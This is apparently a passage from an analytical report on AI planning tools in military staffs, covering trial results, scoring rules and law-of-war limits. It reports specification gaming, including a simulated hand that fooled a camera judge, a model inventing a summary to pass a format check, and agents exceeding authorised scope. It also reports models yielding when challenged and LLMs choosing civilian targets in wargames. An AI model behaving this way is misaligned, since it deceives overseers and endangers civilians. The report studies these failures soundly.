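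COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after corrections. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave each unit one order at the start, which the unit followed until the battle ended, while the human expert and the trained programs gave new orders throughout. The experiment therefore compared writing a plan with commanding a battle, so its results don't show whether COA-GPT's plans were bad or were decent but never adjusted.

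GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The Army tried out a later version of COA-GPT in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several headquarters can now mark up a shared map to show the software what they want, and researchers can swap AI components without rebuilding the system. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Its account, published on 24 July, five days before the experiment ended, gives no win rates, error rates or comparison with a human staff.

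### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software developers built planning tools and the Air Force compared them with human crews. It claimed that the tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second experiment, people and software matched weapons and aircraft to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that some of the machine's plans were not fully viable. The errors were subtle, and he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather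 (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The developers had only two weeks, which he said was too little time to build in all the checks.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of the roughly 300 solutions per problem were valid, about 90 would be wrong, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them.

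The third experiment, DASH-3, took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with seven development teams and crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The tools now had to combine many elements in one plan, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, jamming and cyber support it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90 per cent faster.

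Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained the human crews' results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. They allowed one hour and put the crews under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to tables of missile and jammer performance. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software could access all of it throughout. The company behind the best tool had also tidied every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance for its software.

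The 48 per cent figure therefore describes people under strain on unfamiliar problems, and is weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do on its usual work. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several tools against human performance in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the results for the other tools, the results for the best human crew or the number of plans the evaluators judged.

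Claude's example from the second experiment involved weather, which the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include. The organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's drafts "80% solutions" and a good starting point. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

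A larger follow-up in May 2026 again produced faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analysing the data in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

### A brigade that wrote its own plans

Colonel Ryan Bell, commander of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, had spent a year giving each staff section language models adapted to military doctrine. In April 2026 the brigade went to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where units fight a mock battle against a live opposing force. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports that Bell's staff still wrote the courses of action themselves. Bell said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space."

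The staff used the models for tasks surrounding the plan. Within half an hour of receiving an order from division, the brigade could send out a warning order, which lets units start preparing early. In a defensive battle, orders usually reach the battalions at about the time enemy scouts appear, but this time the battalions had theirs ready 72 hours early. They built every obstacle in the plan, rehearsed, and then built more. The defence held against three mock chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources over ten days. Bell thought AI could help test courses of action as well, and faster orders left his staff more time for wargaming.

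No second brigade fought the same battle without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the models. Bell's view of AI-generated courses of action is a professional judgement, since his staff did not use any in the exercise.

Other evidence partly supports him. Wilcox and Metcalf write that in experiments with Army staff officers, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem more closely with 424 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese wargaming platform. People scored 79.9 out of 100 and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. Doubao-v1 came fairly close to people on questions about where units stood in relation to each other, scoring 71.3 to their 80.1. On questions about what the whole situation meant, it scored 29.2 and people scored 85.9. These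 models had more trouble drawing conclusions from a map than reading positions off it. Models newer than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better.

The Air Force and Bell can both be right because they were asking for different things. The DASH problems mostly involved choosing among known aircraft, weapons and routes, with tables for range, fuel and the probability of a hit. A ground attack may depend on which ridge will hide a company, or whether a wet track will support its vehicles, and much of that information isn't in any table. COA-GPT avoided this difficulty because its written description reduced the terrain to a river and four pairs of coordinates.

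The tools may have differed too. Neither account of DASH-3 specifies whether the best tool was a language model, and a tool that calculated routes with conventional software would not have the weakness Bell described. Bell's comparison was also with a trained staff doing familiar work, a higher standard than a crew under time pressure on an unfamiliar problem.

A NATO trial in November 2025 also suggests that preparation affects results. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that when AI played a whole wargame by itself, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In games with people, it followed the rules much better once the organisers supplied those rules in a structured format.

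### Trials at the military colleges

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the second step of Army planning, in about five hours with minimal help from AI. Two others used language-model agents and finished in two hours, including an hour of setup. The larger group therefore spent roughly 70 hours of labour, compared with four for the pair. The agents' mission statement was clearer than the students', but the agents could not draw maps. The organisers rated the agents' briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent when they excluded slides that relied on graphics. The agents' briefing also lacked a risk assessment because nobody had told them to write one.

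The college also used a language model to referee a wargame, as Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* explains. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the model kept favouring the friendly side. A shorter description of the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic results.

In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model calculated that the friendly side would keep 75 per cent of its strength while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The staff thought this far too optimistic, then discovered that the model had included full air and artillery support in its calculation, while the planners had assumed, without noticing, that the support would have little effect. When they told the model to assume weak support, friendly strength fell to 55 per cent. This shows only that the model responded sensibly to a change in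 its inputs. The organisers took it as proof that the first answer was sound, but the same model produced every figure. The exercise did uncover an assumption that nobody on the staff had stated, which is useful even if all the figures were wrong.

A few students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that they used it most in the early stages, to widen the range of ideas, and when working outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when he had to plan supplies or information operations. Students working within their own specialty often found the output redundant. Planners' impressions of the output seem to depend on how well they know the field, so they are weak evidence that a machine's idea is creative.

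Using a language model early also risks narrowing a team's thinking at the stage when it should be considering alternatives. This happened in a wargame at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025, where Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team ask GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked plausible but required resources the team did not have. The players took half an hour to realise this, and one still defended the plan on the grounds that the machine had approved it, a case of automation bias.

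The War College has tested newer models in its oral examination, a 90-minute test that students take after their core courses. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report that eight examiners questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. All four passed. On a scale where 4.33 is an A+, Claude averaged 3.98 and the others between 3.28 and 3.38. The examiners knew they were grading AI models, which may have affected the marks.

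All four models tended to give in when an examiner challenged them. This is a serious fault in a planning assistant, because a commander who objects to a sound plan needs to hear the case for it. The examination tested the models' grasp of strategic ideas in conversation and did not require them to produce a plan that anyone could carry out or wargame.

### Plans against an enemy who chooses

Most of these trials judged plans against a fixed problem, and COA-GPT's enemy followed a script. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, asked what happens when the enemy compares several plans before choosing one. Their software, COA-Bench, generated 50 artificial scenarios, from air-defence battles to the evacuation of civilians, and plans for Blue and its enemy, Red. Each plan received a quality score q based on its effectiveness e, cost c and risk r:

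q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

The two scores then gave Blue's advantage:

advantage = (q_Blue − q_Red + 2) / 4

The advantage is 0.5 when the two plans are equally good. Blue kept the same plan throughout. Blue's average advantage was 0.516 when Red used a single random plan, and 0.485 when Red drew eight random plans and used the one with the highest score. In a simple simulated battle, Blue's win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent. Drawing 16 plans lowered Blue's advantage only a little more, to 0.479.

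Vidra and colleagues conclude that a plan can look strong only because the test included a single enemy reply. The point is sound, but the enemy in their test adapts in a very limited way. The scoring formula subtracts Red's score from Blue's, so whichever of Red's eight plans scores highest is its best reply to every possible Blue plan. In Colonel Blotto, the best way to divide the platoons depends on what the opponent does. A real enemy who learned that Blue would cross by the northern bridge would defend it, but this benchmark cannot reward that response.

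The researchers then gave Blue a planning council. Five programs proposed plans from the perspective of different specialties, such as intelligence and supply. Others criticized the proposals, and a final program revised the best two. Blue won 82 per cent of its battles, no more than it had with its original plan against the best of eight. The revised plans did differ more from one another than the first drafts had.

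Vidra and colleagues generated the plans by simple random sampling. Their software includes an option to use a language model, but they did not evaluate it. Their work offers a way to test language-model plans, but no evidence yet on how well such plans perform.

### Speed, validity and novelty

Speed, validity and novelty are separate qualities of a draft plan. The trials provide good evidence that software takes less time than people to go from request to draft. They provide mixed evidence on validity, the share of drafts that would work with the forces available. None of them measured novelty, which is how far a draft departs from what competent officers would have proposed.

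Some of the scoring methods would have penalised originality. At the staff college, a rating of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the students' work, so an insight that all fourteen had missed would have lowered the machine's score. When COA-Bench's council chose a plan, it weighted conformity to doctrine two and a half times as heavily as difference from the other proposals. The War College examiners could reward creative thinking, but only as part of a single grade for strategic thinking. In DASH-3 and the COA-GPT experiment, an effective plan earned the same credit whether it was obvious or surprising.

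People and machines worked on the same problems in DASH-3, so evaluators could have counted the valid machine options that no crew proposed. This count would have been a rough measure, because an option that a rushed crew missed may be obvious to a rested one.

A tool that drafts hundreds of options might find an unusual one that works, but the odds depend on how many separate ideas the options contain. Suppose one idea in a hundred is creative, and a tool drafts 300 options. If every option contains a separate idea, the chance that at least one is creative is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the options are variations on five ideas, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

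### How alike the models' ideas are

Research outside the military suggests that language models often return to the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 requests with no single right answer. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave similar answers, sometimes sharing long stretches of wording. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, did not make the answers diverse, and high temperatures tended to make the text incoherent. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all fell into two groups.

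Asking a language model to be more creative may not make its proposals much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) used prompts designed to break models out of habitual ideas and found that the answers still converged, mostly on digital and technological solutions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of research on the diversity of model output, cites evidence that people who use language models as creative aids also produce ideas more like one another's. Staffs that consult the same model could therefore become more predictable even if officers write every plan themselves.

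The evidence is disputed, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 750 answers from 15 models and did not find two tight groups. It also argues that the earlier study judged similarity badly. Two answers to the same request will resemble each other just because they share a subject, so a fair test would compare them with answers to that request that express different ideas. The earlier study also had no human baseline, so people might have repeated themselves just as much.

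Both objections matter for battle plans. Two plans to seize the same bridge will both mention the bridge, the river and the tanks, so software that compares wording will rate them as similar even if one is a frontal assault and the other a night crossing upstream. A proper test would compare which units go where and when. It would also need to include human plans, because Brender found that staffs repeat themselves too.

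The military evidence is thin, and these studies did not test battle plans. When the War College examiners let the models choose one of the American military's regional commands to discuss, all four picked the Indo-Pacific. Boyce and colleagues think this is probably because so much has been published on that region. Claude gave two separate panels nearly identical opening answers to the question. Many officers would also have picked the Indo-Pacific, so the choice suggests that the models' answers are similar, not that their judgement is bad.

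Several models could agree on a plan and still surprise a human staff, if no officer would have proposed it. But an enemy using the same commercial models could predict that plan. A staff could lower this risk by writing its own options first, then asking several different models for plans that use none of the same routes or timings. It would still have to check that the plans work, since a model can easily meet such a request with one that is unusual but unworkable.

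## Writing goals, orders and the law of war into a planning system

An unusual plan can be workable and still be one the commander does not want or the law forbids. Human staffs discard many such plans without being told to. An officer ordered to seize a bridge knows that the brigade must be fit to fight again next week and that the village beside the road is not a target, even if the order mentions neither. Planning software works from what people give it, which may be a score, a written instruction or a list of prohibitions, and it may ignore anything they leave out.

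### Two plans worth 120 points

In the COA-GPT experiment, Goecks and Waytowich graded plans with a simple rule. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit that the enemy destroyed and 10 for each retreat over a bridge that a unit had already crossed. In symbols:

S = 10a + 10e − 10l − 10r

Here a is the number of units across, e the enemy units destroyed, l the friendly units lost and r the retreats. Consider two plans in which nobody retreats:

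| Plan | Units across | Enemy units destroyed | Friendly units lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 | 80 + 60 − 20 = 120 |
| B | 8 | 14 | 10 | 80 + 140 − 100 = 120 |

The friendly force starts with 16 units, so plan A leaves 14 and plan B leaves six. A commander who expects a counter-attack in the morning would want plan A. One who has fresh troops on the way and wants to wreck the enemy force might prefer plan B. The rule rates the plans equally because it gives a friendly unit the same weight as an enemy unit. If each friendly unit lost subtracts w points instead of 10, plan A scores 140 − 2w and plan B scores 220 − 10w. Plan A scores higher when w is more than 10 and plan B when it is less, so choosing w is a command decision, even if a programmer makes it.

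Under this rule, a unit that crosses a bridge and then withdraws gains 10 points and loses 10, while a unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and dies there finishes 10 points up. A program that learned from this score would therefore favour last stands over withdrawals. The penalty for retreating presumably stops units from collecting points by driving back and forth, but it also punishes sensible withdrawals.

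The mission was to seize the objective called Lion, but the rule awards no points for reaching it. Harm to civilians does not affect the score either, so plan A would still score 120 if it included shelling a village on the way to the river.

Goecks and Waytowich used the score only to grade finished plans, not to train the language model. They also reported losses separately, which would let a reader tell plan A from plan B. The danger grows when a staff uses such a score to choose a plan. If the staff asks a language model for 300 drafts and keeps the one with the most points, it is optimising for the score even though the model was never trained on it.

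Armies deal with the same problem among people by stating the commander's intent. A subordinate ordered to seize a bridge "so that the division can cross tomorrow" knows that plan B has failed if six surviving units cannot hold the bridge overnight. A language model can at least take such a sentence as input, whereas someone has to turn it into numbers for a simulator. The staff still has to check that the plan serves the purpose and doesn't just repeat the wording.

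### Specification gaming

Eurisko's fleet, which destroyed its own ships to get round the rules, was an early case of specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. These three come from reinforcement learning:

- Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down.
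- In a boat-racing game, programmers added points for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage progress. The agent went round in circles and hit the same blocks again and again instead of finishing the race.
- A simulated hand had to grasp an object while a person watched through a camera and judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it.

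The example of the hand is the closest to military planning, because a commander also judges a plan by what appears on a screen. A planning program trained on officers' approval could learn to produce convincing briefings for bad plans.

Training rewards any solution that scores well, whether the designers would admire it or reject it, so the same search finds both kinds. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 and the upturned Lego block on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective line between them. They add that a weaker algorithm may miss the loophole and produce something closer to what the designers intended, so better search makes careful specification more important.

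People sometimes disagree about whether a solution is good tactics or gaming. The head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials broke safety rules that apply to American training flights but that the contest didn't impose. Whether the attacks were gaming depends on whether those rules were part of the task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues that describes a faulty score more exactly. Under it, a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce what the designer really wants. Suppose the commander in the bridge example thinks each lost friendly unit should subtract 15 points, but the software subtracts only 10. Plan A is really worth 80 + 60 − 30 = 110. If the search improves plan B so that it destroys 15 enemy units instead of 14, plan B's score rises to 130, which beats plan A's 120, but its real worth is only 80 + 150 − 150 = 80. Choosing plan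 B over plan A therefore raises the score by 10 points but lowers the real worth by 30.

Language models game specifications too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording a sale that didn't qualify. In another, it had to summarise an article, but the file was empty, and the prompt explained that a check would look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, made up a summary. A planning assistant might likewise invent a figure when a fuel report is missing, and the figure would pass any check that looked only for a complete plan.

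All the leading models in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each with one version from before and one from after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The later versions gamed tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average increase was 301 per cent in programming tasks and 43 per cent in the others, which are more like planning. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. The researchers deliberately made the exploits easy, so these rates do not predict how often a military planning tool would cheat. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests.

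### Penalties and hard limits

Designers can add a prohibition to a score by penalizing plans that break it or by ruling those plans out. Let S(p) be the score of plan p and V(p) the number of protected sites, such as hospitals or villages, that the plan attacks.

Penalty: choose the plan with the highest S(p) − λV(p)

Hard limit: choose the plan with the highest S(p) among those with V(p) ≤ K

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each forbidden attack, and K is the most forbidden attacks the designers will allow, which here should be zero.

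Suppose plan A scores 120 and attacks no protected site, while plan C scores 170 but shells a village. With the penalty λ set at 40, plan C is worth 130, so the software chooses it. The designers then raise λ to 60, which cuts plan C to 110, and the software returns to plan A. But a longer search finds plan D, which also shells the village and scores 190. It is worth 130 after the penalty, so the software chooses it over plan A. A hard limit of zero attacks on protected sites would rule out plans C and D, whatever they score.

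A large enough penalty has the same effect. If the penalty for one forbidden attack is larger than the difference between the best and worst possible scores, no plan can make up for it. With a smaller penalty, a plan that includes a violation can still score highest if its military result is good enough, and a stronger search is more likely to find such a plan.

Hard limits also have drawbacks. Sometimes no plan will meet them all, and the software then has to report this rather than relax a limit without saying so. The software can apply limits only to what is on its map, so they won't protect a hospital that is missing from it. And when the software has to estimate harm, a long search will favour plans whose harm it underestimates, for the same reason that it favours plans the simulator overrates.

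Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, compares the two methods in a much simpler setting. A simulated robot has to carry four patches of dirt to a bin on a grid of 25 squares. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so the robot can also raise its reading by laying a rug over the dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. For this small world, Osei proves an exact equation:

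gain in sensor reading = dirt delivered + dirt hidden or never delivered

If a hard limit keeps the last term at or below K, the robot must deliver at least the gain in the reading minus K. This holds in every run, whereas a penalty only discourages cheating.

Osei tested only the penalty. A robot that learned from the sensor alone covered two patches with rugs and delivered none. A second robot, trained with the penalty, used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but one case remained by the equation's count, because the robot finished the run still carrying a third patch. The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from examples of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

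The guarantee depends on a complete list of ways to cheat. Osei's world had only two, but nobody has a complete list for a battle. A plan can harm civilians by hitting them, by cutting off their water, by driving them onto a mined road, or in some way nobody on the staff has thought of.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out with two colleagues in 2009 how hard limits might restrain an armed robot. The U.S. Army's research office paid for the work. Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that decides to attack and the weapon, and works through these steps:

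1. **Proposal.** The robot's control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark". An identification counts only if it is more certain than a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition. Those from the law of war sit in a permanent store that nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement sit in a separate store for each mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one.
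4. **Obligations.** If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If they do not, it blocks the attack, so holding fire is the default.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor takes the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which it would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition and picks the one that does the least harm. If the harm is still too great, it moves to a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, there is no attack.

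The governor uses a table to decide how much harm is too great. The table grades the military need to destroy a target from 1 to 5 and the collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. It permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin and his colleagues stress that these values are hypothetical.

They tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

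The cemetery test shows that the governor can apply a clear rule to clear facts. The taxi test is harder to assess. The governor allowed the possible deaths because somebody had entered "permissible" in the table for low damage at that level of need, and it could not check that entry. Both tests gave the governor correct facts. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately in combat, and the design fails if they do not. If the sensors mistake a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, the governor checks the wrong statements and may permit the attack.

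Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review after the action. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He didn't know whether the U.S. Defense Department intended to use the design.

A planning system could run every attack in a course of action through a similar filter before an officer sees the plan. But a staff may write the plan many hours before the attack, when nobody knows where the taxi will be, so someone or something has to check again before the weapon is released. A filter that examines attacks one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Destroying any one of three bridges might do little harm to a town, while destroying all three could cut it off from the only hospital.

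### Which legal duties fit into a limit

Some duties are easy to write as limits on a plan. Software can store the locations of hospitals and monuments and exclude them as targets, rule out weapons that a treaty bans, and keep artillery fire a set distance from a refugee camp. It can also require a warning before certain attacks, or a named officer's approval. A computer can check whether a plan complies with these limits, as long as its data are correct and up to date.

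The principle of distinction can be only partly written into a planning system. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage. A bridge may meet both conditions while tanks are using it and neither a week later. The law has no "dual-use" category, though the term is commonly applied to bridges and power stations, so at any given moment a bridge is either a military objective or a civilian object. People are even harder to classify, because a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering. A fixed list cannot keep up with these changes, but a plan can state what must be true when the attack begins and who must confirm it.

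Precaution may be the duty with which planning software helps most, because a tool that drafts many options gives commanders more chances to find one that does less harm. A staff could set the military result it needs and ask for the plan that reaches it with the least expected harm:

choose the plan with the lowest C(p) among those with S(p) ≥ s

Here C(p) is the expected civilian harm and s is the score the mission requires. The software then searches for ways to spare civilians as thoroughly as it would otherwise search for ways to destroy units.

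The rule of proportionality, which bans attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, is hard to turn into code. A programmer might write it as C ÷ M ≤ k, where C is the civilian harm, M is the military advantage and k is the highest acceptable ratio, but lawyers have not agreed on a unit for M or a value for k. M also depends on the rest of the campaign and on guesses about what the enemy will do. Suppose an attack on a bridge will probably kill three people who live beside it. If the bridge is the only route for a tank battalion that will otherwise overrun a garrison tonight, many commanders would attack. If the battalion can use two other bridges, the attack would probably kill the same three people but delay the battalion by perhaps half an hour.

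Armies use estimates of civilian deaths to decide who judges whether a strike is proportionate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that American forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had to refer a strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President if they expected it to kill 30 civilians. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. The thresholds did not settle whether a strike was lawful, since one below the limit could still be disproportionate and one above it might be justified by an important enough target. A planning system could similarly have a hard limit on what it may recommend without a more senior decision. Arkin's table, by contrast, is used to judge proportionality itself.

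### Ruses and perfidy

Deception is a useful test of any attempt to write the law into software, because it is one of the tasks for which commanders most want creative plans. The law allows a good deal of deception in the form of ruses of war, which mislead the enemy or lead him to act recklessly. The 1977 protocol lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The Allied effort to make the German command expect a landing at Calais was a ruse.

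The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender in order to open fire is a standard example. The ban protects people beyond the immediate victims, because soldiers who learn that white flags and ambulances may hide attackers will start shooting at real ambulances and at people who are really surrendering.

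Suppose a planning system has to get a brigade across a river with a northern and a southern bridge, and it proposes a ruse. Two platoons go to the southern bridge with inflatable tanks, loudspeakers that play engine noise, and radios that imitate a brigade headquarters. The enemy moves its reserve south, and the real attack crosses in the north. This ruse is lawful because it misleads the enemy only about where the attack will come. The staff would still need to check whether the inflatable tanks are next to a village, because enemy artillery may then hit the people who live there.

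The system's second proposal puts an assault squad into vehicles with red cross markings. The guards at the northern bridge let the vehicles approach because they are forbidden to attack ambulances, and the squad gets out and kills the guards. This is perfidy, and the false use of the red cross is a separate violation.

A score that counts crossings and losses would probably favour the ambulances, which need no decoys and would lead to few friendly losses if the simulated guards obey the law. The plan might even look creative, because it would work and competent officers would be unlikely to propose it, knowing it is a crime. Software that searches for plans people never suggest will therefore find some that people have good reason to avoid, so a staff that rewards novelty has to check legality first.

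Designers could forbid combat troops to use red crosses, white flags, civilian clothes or United Nations badges. That would stop the ambulance plan, but not a boat that sends a false distress signal to lure an enemy patrol close enough to attack, unless somebody had thought to include distress signals. Whether a deception is a ruse or perfidy depends on the belief it creates in the enemy, which the objects involved may not reveal. A better rule would require every deception plan to state what the enemy is supposed to believe, and require a lawyer to review the plan if that belief concerns legal protection. A language model could write the statement, but someone would have to check that it was true.

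### Language models with no legal instructions

A language model's training data includes text about the law of war, so a staff might hope that the model will follow the law unprompted. Drinkall tested targeting decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in an invented 14-day crisis, which began when a country called Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were peace talks, patrols, sanctions and similar measures, and the other half were attacks, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The descriptions were explicit about harm, and the entry for bombing a residential city mentioned widespread civilian casualties.

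Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian target | Civilian targets per simulation | Dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA 3.1 chose civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either model's. The small differences in attacks on dual-use targets could be due to chance, and many of those attacks might have been lawful. The region had no clear effect on attacks against civilians.

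The attacks on civilians became more common as the crisis went on. At least one occurred on 2.5 per cent of simulated days during the first four days of the crisis, and on 25.3 per cent during the last five. For LLaMA 3.1, the figure for the last five days was 47.3 per cent. A test that asks for a single plan would miss this change, which matters for planning tools that revise a plan over many exchanges.

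Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll per attack rose from 16.5 early in the crisis to 27.7 late in it. These figures are rough. Each target's toll is the average of the three deadliest comparable events Drinkall found from the previous decade, and the toll for a refugee camp is 86 in one list and 64 in another. The figures are good enough to compare the models, which is the only use Drinkall claims for them.

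The models chose civilian targets less often per decision than the share of simulations with such a target suggests. Each simulation had 84 turns (six nations over 14 days), so LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian target about once every 24 turns and Gemini 2.5 about once every 93. Even one recommendation in 93 to bomb a hospital would be far too many for a planning tool.

The instructions told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. They did not tell the models to obey the law of war, and described Oceana as ready to absorb international backlash. The benchmark therefore measures how these models acted without a legal instruction. Drinkall did not test whether adding one would have changed the results, or how people would have played the same roles, and acknowledges that a list with so many attacks may have encouraged violence. Newer models have since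 replaced all three. The results are still a good reason to state the law in the prompt and not to rely on the prompt alone. A hard limit would have been easy to add in this simulation because the targets had names like "Civilian Hospital", but it could be harder to add in a real plan, where the target may be a pair of coordinates.

### Legal reviews and systems that keep learning

Before a state uses a new weapon, lawyers are supposed to check whether it can be used lawfully. When states that have joined the 1977 protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol leaves the procedure to each state. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

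It is unclear how far the duty covers planning software. There is a strong case for treating a program that selects missile targets as part of a means or method of warfare, and almost no case for treating one that schedules fuel deliveries that way. Software that drafts whole courses of action falls between the two. Drinkall notes that there is no international consensus on the legal status of language models in armed conflict.

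Reviews work best on systems that don't change. Suppose reviewers run 3,000 independent tests on a fixed version of a program and it never chooses a forbidden target. A program that failed once in a thousand tests on average would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000, so the reviewers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is lower than that. This holds only for that version and for conditions like those in the tests.

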